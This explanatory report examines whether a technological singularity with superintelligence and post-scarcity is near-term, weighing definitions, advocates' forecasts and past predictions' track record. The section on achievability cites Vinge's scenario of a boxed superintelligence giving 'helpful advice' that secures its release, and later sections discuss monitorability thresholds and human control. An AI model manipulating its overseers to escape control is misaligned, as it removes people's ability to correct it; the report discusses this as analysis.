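# Is the technological singularity a near-term, achievable goal? The advocates' case for superintelligence and post-scarcity, and the evidence on it

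## What is being claimed, and what would make it true

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more intelligent than people drive technical change so fast that it transforms human life and cannot be predicted. Authors differ on which part they stress. The idea dates from the first decades of computing, and for most of its history people discussed it in science fiction, on internet forums and in a few academic papers. Some technologists now hold that people can build such machines within years, that the machines will end disease, involuntary death and material scarcity, and that people should work to bring this about.

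### Three ideas under one word

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) considered a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he argued, this machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many later quotations of the passage leave out this condition.

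The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explained how building one machine more intelligent than people could lead to a series of increasingly intelligent machines. Suppose people build a machine that is more intelligent than they are, and therefore better at designing machines. The best machine it can design will then be more intelligent than the best machine people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

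This gives a sequence of ever better machines, but it doesn't say how large the steps are or how long each one takes. Imagine a scale on which the first machine stands 10 points above the best human, the next one 5 points above that, the next 2.5, with the gain halving each time. Every machine in the series designs a better one, and the series never gets more than 20 points above people. An explosion needs the further assumption that the gains don't shrink like this. (It also needs intelligence to be something one can compare across systems on a single scale, which Chalmers grants for the sake of argument and some critics do not.)

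Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, adopted Good's feedback process but drew a different lesson from it. Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, had noticed that writers who extrapolated carefully could not describe a world run by minds greater than their own. For him, the Singularity is the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". AI is one of four routes he describes, along with computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He promised no particular outcome, and the possibilities he describes range from lifetimes about as long as the universe allows to human extinction.

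In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) gives the best-known definition of the singularity, a future period of technical change so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He expects people to merge with their technology until no distinction between human and machine remains. He also expects mortality to be "in our own hands", meaning that people will live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living forever. He bases these predictions on extrapolating a trend he calls the law of accelerating returns.

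Good's argument is about a feedback process, Vinge's is about a limit to prediction, and Kurzweil's is about a transformed way of life. Each of these could occur without the others. Humans could merge with machines, as Kurzweil predicts, through decades of steady progress without an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion could also produce machines that do nothing for human health.

The word also has a stricter sense, borrowed from mathematics, where a singularity is roughly a point at which some quantity becomes infinite. Chalmers describes how this could happen on paper. In his example, computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers themselves run on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the whole infinite series finishes after four years. Chalmers notes that physics rules out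 the infinity, and Kurzweil says that his own growth rates stay finite. Singularity University, a training organisation, uses the word much more loosely. According to Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter by the futurist David Wood, the university's courses apply it to the disruption that follows when a fast-improving technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography overtook film. Singularities in that sense happen fairly often and imply nothing about disease or death.

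These differences affect what an advocate can consistently promise. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), argued that the modest versions of the three ideas support one another while the strong versions conflict. His example is someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of what a computer chip can do) to 2099. That person contradicts Vinge by assuming that a world containing superhuman minds is predictable, and contradicts Good by assuming that those minds won't speed up the trend.

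The claim that superhuman machines will end disease has the same problem, because it predicts what happens past the point where Vinge thinks prediction stops. Wood partly answers this by arguing that one can be sure an event will be enormous without knowing its details, as with a nuclear bomb wired to a random trigger. That seems right, but it only supports confidence in the size of the change. Advocates who promise cures must also show that the change will be for the better, which requires an argument about what the machines will do and who will direct them.

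### AGI, superintelligence and post-scarcity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across nearly all intellectual work. Definitions vary widely, so any forecast has to be read with the definition it uses. Chalmers, for instance, sets his first threshold at the intelligence of an average human, which is much easier to reach than the level of a skilled professional in every field.

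Superintelligence is a higher bar. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Chalmers's definition is much stricter, requiring a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Neither definition requires the machine to be conscious. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone for his argument because, he argues, systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

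Post-scarcity is a condition in which the goods and services people need are so cheap that almost nobody must work to get them. Some things can still be scarce under this definition, such as houses on a particular beach. Cheap production isn't enough to achieve post-scarcity, because a person who has lost a wage and has no other income can't buy even cheap food.

### Five statements that can fail separately

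The advocates' claim contains five statements:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. It will come soon.
3. It will end disease, involuntary death and material scarcity.
4. It will do so soon after it arrives.
5. This outcome is desirable, and worth working towards.

Serious writers accept some of these claims and reject or doubt others. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that machine intelligence will then keep accelerating through several orders of magnitude. He thinks nobody has given good enough reasons to expect such growth, though he does not call it physically impossible. On that view, superintelligence may well be possible, but there is little reason to expect it soon. Chalmers, in 2010, thought superintelligence likely in the long run but said he would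 be surprised to see even human-level AI within three decades. Vinge expected superhuman minds by 2030 and was unsure that people would like the result.

The fourth statement is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a superintelligence designs a perfect drug against a slow disease on its first day. Someone still has to make the drug and get it to patients, and showing that it prevents deaths over ten years may take nearly ten years. Steps like these, which don't speed up when intelligence becomes abundant, are bottlenecks, and they can delay the benefits by decades even if everything the advocates believe about AI is correct.

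In this report, "near-term" means within about ten years of October 2026, or by about 2036. Much of the classic literature works with longer spans. Vinge allowed thirty years. Kurzweil's title called the Singularity "near", but he placed it at around 2045, about four decades away. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote only that people may create human-level AI "this century". Chalmers's formal argument allows centuries for human-level AI, and then decades for each of the two further steps to superintelligence. Even if his argument succeeds on that timescale, it gives very little support to a claim about 2036.

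### Forecasts, goals and what "achievable" requires

A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, while a goal is something that people could bring about by trying. An event can be predictable without being anyone's goal, as an eclipse is, and a goal can be achievable without being likely. For example, a country may be able to wipe out a disease but never do so because it won't pay for the campaign.

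The founding texts present the singularity as both a forecast and a goal. Good forecast that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. He also made it an urgent goal, opening his paper with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Vinge held that the Singularity will happen if it can, because each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. Yet he added that people are "the initiators" and have some freedom to set the initial conditions.

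Claiming that the Singularity is inevitable is in tension with urging people to work for it, because trying to influence a predetermined outcome would be pointless. For this reason the Singularity Institute, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was then called, declined to predict whether the intelligence explosion would go well or badly. An advocate therefore has to say what the effort is meant to change: whether superintelligence arrives, when it arrives, or on what terms.

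Calling the goal achievable commits the advocate to three further things.

One is a known route, meaning a series of steps that people understand well enough to follow from present systems to the result. Vinge's four paths were only candidates for such a route. Chalmers offers a more definite one, the detailed simulation of a human brain. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that such a simulation would behave intelligently. Even if he is right, this establishes only that a route exists in principle, not how anyone could complete it by 2036.

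The advocates' claim also depends on having enough money, skilled people, computing power and electricity. How much is enough depends on how the feedback process works. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates a loop in which AI improves software from loops in which it improves chip designs or expands chip production. Better software may be enough. If it isn't, the process has to wait for new chip factories, which are slow to build. Chalmers adds that having the capacity isn't sufficient, because people may lack the motivation, or a war or other disaster may get in the way. He therefore concludes that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", and he counts deliberate prevention as a defeater.

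The last requirement is enough control over the outcome that people get what they were aiming for. Good's condition about docility belongs here, and Vinge thought it would fail. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. He thought building rules into the machine's mind would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would then favour machines without them. If Vinge is right on both points, superintelligence could be a correct forecast and still not be an achievable goal, because people would not get the machine they set out to make.

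### How the probabilities combine

It matters to keep the statements apart because all of them together can be much less likely than any one alone. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2035, a 40% chance that it ends most disease within a decade if it arrives, and a 60% chance that it stays safe and widely shared if both of those happen. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12, or 12%.

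| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence by 2035 | 1 − 0.5 | 50% |
| Superintelligence by 2035, but most disease remains a decade later | 0.5 × 0.6 | 30% |
| Superintelligence ends most disease, but is unsafe or benefits only a few | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 8% |
| The whole claim comes true | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 12% |

None of the three starting numbers is especially pessimistic. If someone became certain that superintelligence will arrive by 2035 but kept the other two numbers the same, the total would rise only to 24%. If all three were equal, each would have to be about 80% for the whole claim to be more likely than not. The success in the last row could come as late as 2045, so even in this version only the arrival of superintelligence is near-term.

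Each number after the first is conditional. The 60% applies only to worlds in which a superintelligence has already ended most disease. Someone in those worlds has presumably managed to direct it to a useful task, so a person could reasonably choose a higher figure than if they assumed only that superintelligence exists.

The method is also open to abuse, because anyone can make an outcome look improbable by cutting it into a dozen steps and giving each a cautious 70%, which comes to about 1%. Each factor therefore needs its own evidence. The 12% is also the chance of only one path, and ordinary medicine, or AI well short of superintelligence, might end much disease anyway. But the calculation leaves out ageing and material scarcity, and requiring success on those as well can only lower the total.

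## The case as its advocates state it

Kurzweil has argued for about 25 years that a singularity is coming, basing his case mostly on long-run trends in computing. Today's other well-known advocates run technology companies. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and both companies sell access to AI models. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind and a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to look for new drugs. Elon Musk's companies make AI models and are developing humanoid robots.

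All five stand to gain if customers and investors believe them. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in late October 2026, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Kurzweil works for Google, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*. He said in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) that he is involved with a company developing artificial kidneys. These commercial interests are a good reason to examine each argument's assumptions closely, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

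### A trend that outlasts its technologies

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that evolution speeds up because each stage produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses to go further in less time. DNA, for example, gave early life a way to record what had worked. Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he expects it to speed up for the same reason, as when engineers use today's computers to design the next ones. He also describes a second feedback, in which people put more money into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and the growth rate itself increases.

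Kurzweil accepts that progress in any one technology follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat. But he thinks a new technology takes over each time one levels off, so the overall trend continues. His main evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which plots the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

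Kurzweil's data points for computing speed per dollar curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. Moore's law describes only the fifth of the technologies he plotted, integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 at the latest and three-dimensional circuits to succeed it.

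He backs the graph with a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, so V = aW. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so dW/dt = bV. Putting the two together gives dW/dt = abW, which is ordinary exponential growth. Now suppose that spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially. Then dW/dt = abNW, and the growth rate abN is itself rising exponentially. Kurzweil calls this a double exponential, and fits one to the data:

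calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

To get dates from the curve, he estimates how much computing a brain does. His figure is 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. On the curve, $1,000 buys that much computing around 2023 and the capacity of ten billion brains by about 2049. The dates aren't very sensitive to the brain estimate, because around 2023 the curve rises slightly more than twofold a year. If a brain turned out to need ten times as much computing, the first date would slip by only about three years.

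Kurzweil makes a broader claim, estimating that the pace of technical progress as a whole doubles every decade and that the twenty-first century will therefore produce about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Counting the first decade at twice the 2000 pace (20 years of progress), the second at four times (40 years), and so on up to the tenth (10,240 years) gives a total of 20,460 years, which matches his estimate. By the same count, the first 25 years produce a century of progress.

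Kurzweil used this to answer a Nobel laureate who had said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. He agreed that the technology needed a hundred years of progress at the current pace, but concluded that it would take only 25 calendar years. He thinks most forecasters make the same mistake as the laureate, because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line.

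Critics often object that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as it does for rabbits that reach a new continent. Kurzweil replies that technological progress depends on the tools produced in earlier stages and the variety of the surrounding world, and that neither is close to running out. He accepts that matter and energy ultimately limit computing, but in his models computing doesn't approach that limit this century.

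### From computing power to merger

Kurzweil thinks a computer with the capacity of a brain would still need what he calls the software of intelligence, and that the most promising way to get it is to copy the brain's design. Researchers could slice a frozen brain into thin layers and scan each one. He wrote that by 2030 they could also send billions of nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, through the capillaries of a living brain to scan it from inside.

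He expects a machine that reaches the human level to pass it quickly, because computers already have some large advantages. One computer can copy a skill from another. His team spent years teaching one computer to recognise continuous speech, and any other computer could then load the result in seconds. Electronic circuits can also run millions of times faster than neurons, and computers remember huge numbers of facts without error. He asks what a thousand scientists would do if each were a thousand times more intelligent than today's and worked a thousand times faster. He answers that they would invent, among other things, a way to become even more intelligent, which is the feedback process Good described, but with people as part of it.

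Kurzweil expects nanobots to enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it directly to remote computers in the cloud. Mediafax quotes him as predicting that this will expand human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. He told Science Friday that it would feel much like thinking does now, except that people could think deeper thoughts and get information without typing a question into a phone.

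The merger is also Kurzweil's answer to the worry that machines will take over. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he describes 2045 as the point when people no longer control AI. But he thinks the new intelligence will grow out of human civilisation and remain part of it. He expects superhuman minds to look like "transcendent servants" to people who choose to stay as they are, and to meet human needs with a trivial share of their capacity.

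Kurzweil has kept his dates but changed parts of the argument behind them. In 2024, the year he published *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he told Science Friday that he still expected AGI, meaning a computer that can do basically anything a human can, by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. His price-performance graph then ran from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to 135 billion. That is about 54 doublings over what he counts as 81 years, or one every 18 months. He now calls the line on the logarithmic graph absolutely straight, whereas it curved upward in his 2001 essay. He also said he had estimated that matching a human would take about a trillion calculations per second, one 20,000th of the figure in the essay.

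Kurzweil told BBC Science Focus that his 2029 date for AGI was starting to look conservative. He kept the date on the *Moonshots* podcast, as quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*. He expected earlier systems to remind people of AGI, but thought that "we really won't be convinced in 2026".

Kurzweil promises practical benefits along the way. He expects medicine to start adding at least a year of life expectancy per calendar year between 2029 and 2035. He also told Science Friday that solar and wind output doubles every four years, and that at this rate they would meet all energy needs in about ten years. On jobs, he points out that nobody in 1800 could have named the occupations that replaced the ones machines destroyed. But he expects this shift in work to happen much faster, and according to Origo's *Megvan a dátum* (2026), he considers an unconditional basic income necessary.

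### Cheap intelligence, cheap energy and robots

The economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's book when it came out in 2005. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) looks back at that review and remarks that nearly all of today's claims were already in it. The company leaders reach similar conclusions with a shorter argument. They say little about a century of computing history and focus on what AI systems can already do and what happens when those systems help build their successors.

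In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman declared that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He thinks the hardest part is over, because the scientific insights behind OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models will carry the field a long way. His central premise is that human progress has long been limited by intelligence, which supplies ideas, and energy, by which he means the ability to carry them out. He expects both to become abundant in the 2030s. He writes that with abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, people can in theory have anything else.

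Altman describes several self-reinforcing processes. In one, AI helps researchers do AI research. He grants that this is far from a system that rewrites its own code autonomously, but calls it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He argues that if AI lets researchers do a decade's work in a year, or in a month, progress will be much faster. In another, the money that AI earns pays for more data centres, which run more powerful AI.

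Robots are the physical counterpart. If people make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots can then run the whole supply chain, from mining and refining to trucks and factories, they can build more robots. The larger workforce can then build more chip factories and data centres. This would shorten the wait for new chip factories that Forethought's analysis identified.

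Altman's claim about prices rests on the same process. The price of AI now has to cover chips, buildings and labour as well as electricity. If machines produce the data centres, he argues, those other costs should shrink until intelligence costs little more than the electricity it uses. He says the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. At an illustrative 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, one dollar would buy the electricity for almost 20,000 such queries.

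He attached dates to some of the nearer steps:

- In 2025, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that can do real cognitive work
- In 2026, probably, systems that can reach novel insights
- In 2027, possibly, robots that can do tasks in the real world

For 2035 he offers only examples of what might happen, such as solving high-energy physics one year and starting to colonise space the next. He doesn't promise an end to disease or death by any date.

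Altman calls the singularity "gentle" in his title because he thinks each advance will seem astonishing briefly and then ordinary, just as an exponential curve looks vertical to people facing forwards and flat to people looking back. In his example, people were amazed that AI could write a good paragraph, and soon wondered when it would write a good novel. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but also expects the world to become richer so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. He expects new jobs to appear as well, partly because people care far more about other people than about machines.

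The forecast has two conditions, which must be met in order. The first is that developers solve the alignment problem, which Altman defines as being able to guarantee that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. He gives social media feeds as an example of failure, since they serve a user's short-term impulses at the expense of what the user wants on reflection. The second is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country control too much of it.

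Musk promises more than Altman and explains less about how it will happen. At an investment conference in November 2026, he said that superintelligence will "saturate all human needs by far", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity*. He said that anyone who wished for a castle could have one, which the AI would make as a side project. He also predicted a "universal extremely high income" and better medical care for everyone than the best available today.

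He argues that AI, robotics and energy together would lower costs and raise productivity. If robots can do the physical work and AI can direct them, output no longer depends on how many people are willing to work. He has in mind an income much higher than the floor that a basic income usually provides. But IBTimes UK found no date in his remarks, no level of income, and no account of who would pay it.

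### Altman's later limits

Altman has revised parts of his case since June 2025. TechRadar compared the essay with a statement of OpenAI's principles that he signed in 2026, and noted that the statement mentions AGI only in passing and is mostly about deploying AI widely.

In an August 2026 interview, reported in Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), Altman conceded that he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, he had thought AI would quickly reorder the software industry. But companies don't change how they buy software or organise work just because a better model comes out. He gave himself as an example, since he has Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but still opens emails, copies and pastes text, and keeps to-do lists as he has for twenty years.

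This adds a limit that the 2025 essay hardly considered, since people could go on working much as before even if intelligence and energy were both abundant. He also said that building computing capacity was rapidly becoming one of the most expensive infrastructure projects in history, so the cost of intelligence still has far to fall before electricity is the main part of it.

The larger revision concerns superintelligence itself. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement dated 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposes limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. It argues that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if its makers have aligned it perfectly. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* credits the statement to Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI.

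In June 2025 Altman treated alignment as the step that made everything after it safe enough to spread widely. He wrote that nobody knew how far AI could go beyond the human level, "but we are about to find out". Now he thinks society has to decide how far it should go. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, he said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows and as people become more capable. He admitted that this was not a natural position for him.

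OpenAI also wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, along with other tests. The first threshold would require monitorability, meaning that people can still follow what a model is doing. OpenAI wants every leading company to accept such standards, because a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. It says that it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

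OpenAI still calls it imperative to keep building more intelligent AI, for the sake of science and medicine among other things. But it says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. On the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, Altman said that AI developers had not done a great job of explaining why the possible downsides are worth it. People hear that AI may cure cancer someday, he said, and also that they may have no job and no say in their own future.

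### What more intelligence can speed up

Amodei asks a question that Kurzweil and Altman mostly leave aside: how much does extra intelligence help with a given task, and how soon? Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, avoids the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and loaded with science fiction. He writes instead about "powerful AI", a system with these properties:

- It is more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and can prove unsolved theorems or write difficult software from scratch.
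- It can use text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, as a person working remotely does.
- It can work by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and ask for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
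- The copies can work separately or together.

Dario Amodei summarizes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. In January 2026 he wrote that it might come within one to two years (Fortune, 2026).

Amodei rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world in days, which is what he takes "the Singularity" to mean. He draws on economics to explain why. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots achieves very little if it has no spare planes. Research has similar bottlenecks. Cells take days to grow, useful data may not exist, some systems are too complex to predict, laws and habits slow people down, and the laws of physics can't be broken.

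He also thinks AI can contribute a lot despite these limits, because a very capable system can look for ways around many of them, for example by inventing a laboratory method that replaces experiments on live animals. So he expects the limits to constrain AI heavily at first and less over time. He thinks AI systems will probably improve AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine, because a still more intelligent system runs into the same outside limits. His case therefore barely relies on the strong version of Good's intelligence explosion.

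Amodei applies this framework to five areas, and his confidence falls as he moves from technology to society. He is most confident about biology and health, where he predicts that 50 to 100 years of progress could happen in 5 to 10. Neuroscience and mental health come next, and he expects the same acceleration there to cure or prevent most mental illness. He adds that research on how artificial neural networks compute should help explain real brains, since experiments are much easier to do on software than on animals. He leaves out uploading minds into computers, which he thinks is possible in principle but unlikely in this period.

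He is hopeful but not confident about poverty, because corruption and weak institutions are harder for intelligence to solve than scientific problems. Average output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He expects AI's medical advances to reach poor countries fairly quickly. He also hopes for growth fast enough to make those countries richer than rich ones are now, but he says that people who start behind won't fully catch up in the first few years.

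Peace and government are harder still. Amodei sees no built-in reason for AI to favour democracy, because AI also aids propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of advanced chips, gain a clear lead in AI, and then share the benefits with countries that support its aims. He says people will have to fight for this outcome.

His last area is work and meaning. He isn't very worried about meaning, since most people already enjoy things that others do better, but he is more worried about income. As long as AI can do only 90% of a job, he argues, people will stay employed doing the remaining 10% and become more productive. In the long run, he expects AI to become so effective and cheap that this no longer holds, and the economy will need a new way to distribute what it produces. He thinks a universal basic income might be a small part of the answer,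 but doesn't claim to know the rest.

His 5-to-10-year period starts only when powerful AI exists. If that happened in 2027 or 2028, in line with his January 2026 statement, the benefits would come between 2032 and 2038. Even then, he presents the outcome as what could happen "if everything goes right" and says it will take a huge effort by many people.

Amodei dislikes it when leaders of AI companies talk as though they were prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thinks it "dangerous to view practical technological goals in essentially religious terms". That is one reason he usually talks about risks rather than benefits. Another is that praise for AI from an AI company can sound like propaganda. But his main reason, or at least the first he gives, is that he thinks market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway unless the risks derail everything, whereas what people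 do now can greatly change the risks. This gives people a reason to work for a good outcome even if they consider the technology inevitable. He doesn't claim that fair distribution or democracy is inevitable, and he directly asks people to work for them.

Hassabis makes a similar case from AlphaFold, his company's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which brought him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei treats its success as a proof of principle for AI in biology, although in a narrow domain. Hassabis compares problems like protein structure prediction to root nodes on a tree, because solving one opens many lines of research. He hopes more general systems will solve similar problems in the search for new materials and sources of energy.

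In April 2025 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help to cure all disease, perhaps within the next decade or so, and that he expected AGI in five to ten years. He calls the longer-term result "radical abundance", a world in which scientific advances have removed scarcity. That August he told the *Guardian* that society would have to share the gains fairly, which he called more of a political question than a technical one.

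### The promises side by side

The five differ most on death and scarcity. Only Kurzweil makes control over ageing central to his case, while Amodei says only that with luck the next generation may be able to live as long as they want. Musk promises the most complete end to scarcity but gives no date for it. None of the five says that superintelligence and all three of its promised benefits will arrive by 2036.

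| Advocate | What he promises | By when | Through what mechanism | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | AGI, control over ageing, then human intelligence expanded a millionfold | AGI by 2029; ageing 2029–2035; singularity 2045 | Exponential growth in computing per dollar, then a link between brains and the cloud | The trend continues through new technologies, and people merge with machines |
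| Altman | Abundant intelligence and energy, and much faster science | The 2030s | AI that speeds AI research, and robots that build robots and data centres | Alignment, then wide access; since November 2026, also limits on how far AI exceeds people |
| Amodei | Defeat of most diseases and mental illness; less poverty; possibly stronger democracy | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI, which he thought in January 2026 might be one to two years away | Millions of AI researchers who also direct experiments | Everything goes right: developers prevent the risks, and people work to spread the benefits |
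| Musk | All needs met, a very high income and excellent medical care for everyone | No date | Superintelligence, humanoid robots and cheap energy | None stated in the reported remarks |
| Hassabis | The end of disease, then "radical abundance" | Disease perhaps by about 2035; AGI 2030–2035 | AI that solves basic scientific problems on which many others depend | Society shares the gains fairly |

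## How earlier predictions turned out

Most of the dates in the advocates' case are still in the future, but people have made similar dated predictions since the 1960s, and many of those dates have passed. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, and none was. A few failures like this don't show that the next date is wrong, but a longer record shows which kinds of forecast tend to fail and by how much.

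### A plan to reach the Singularity by 2010

The clearest example of the singularity treated as a project, with steps, a budget and a deadline, is more than 25 years old. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works toward it, not just someone who believes it will happen. The reward he described was endless growth for every human being and "life without bound, without end". He accepted that this might be unattainable, for instance because superintelligences might have no reason to like people and might break them up for their atoms.

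*The Plan to Singularity* (1999) sets out how he meant to get there:

1. Volunteers write an open-source architecture for AI, called Aicore. It supplies general reasoning, and programmers add modules for particular subjects, such as cash-flow analysis.
2. Companies adopt it, at first mainly to make software cheaper to write and debug. Their profits create an AI industry, which brings in more programmers and more computing power.
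3. Researchers use the results to build a "seed AI". It starts out less intelligent than a person, but it can redesign itself, and then do so again with the intelligence it has gained.
4. They run the finished program on rented supercomputers until it passes the human level.

A new non-profit, the Singularity Institute, would organise the work. Yudkowsky guessed it would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of surviving three years.

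He set a target of 2010 for AI and said that 2005 would be better, though his best guess for when it would arrive without any special effort was 2020. He chose the earlier target because of nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things atom by atom. He thought there was an even chance of having it by 2010, and expected powerful organisations to turn it into weapons that could wipe out humanity. He thought a friendly superintelligence might prevent that if it came first. AI therefore had to arrive about ten years earlier than he expected, which he considered plausible because extra money and people could speed up its development fairly easily.

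The Singularity Institute opened in July 2000. Yudkowsky then noted in the plan that much of it was obsolete, because a private team might be able to build the seed AI without an AI industry or open-source volunteers. By the end of 2010, neither seed AI nor nanotechnological weapons existed, so he had misjudged both the project and the deadline. He later came to oppose the race to superintelligence.

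A project on this budget is weak evidence of what today's AI companies can do, but it is some evidence that the route is hard to know in advance. Yudkowsky was confident that a mind would need a huge amount of original design, and rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. Today's leading systems, very large neural networks trained on vast amounts of text, are much closer to the approach he rejected. His guess that programming would be a natural early market for AI has held up far better.

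Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It didn't arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still about four years away. He also made the bolder prediction that people would have the means to create such an intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. Whether they had the means by then is debatable, but they hadn't created one.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

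Kurzweil has given his critics much more to check. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes everyday life in 2009, 2019 and later decades. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), he told a blogger that 89 of the book's 108 predictions for 2009 were entirely correct and another 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. He counted both groups to reach 102 out of 108, or 94%. By his own assessment, 82% had come true by the end of 2009.

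John Rennie, the journalist who wrote the article, thought Kurzweil got such scores by reading his own words very generously. For example, Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, and he insisted that many if not most new chips were already three-dimensional. A 2008 market survey projected that they would reach about 25% of the memory market by 2015 and about 6% of the rest of the chip market. Kurzweil also claimed success for his prediction of eyeglasses that project images into the eye, arguing that a few such systems existed and that he had never said they would be common.

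Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised a more independent check. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), nine volunteers rated 172 predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". For a separate group recruited through the website Youtopia, the figures were 30% and 57%.

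In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers returned assessments, and 24 of them judged every statement. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% impossible to decide, 15% weakly false and 52% false (the figures total 101% because of rounding).

The blogger Dan Luu was stricter still, putting Kurzweil's accuracy at 7% based on a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had used the same list to credit him with 86% accuracy.

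| Who judged | What they judged | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% | 6%, including partly correct ones |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 predictions for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | Predictions for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
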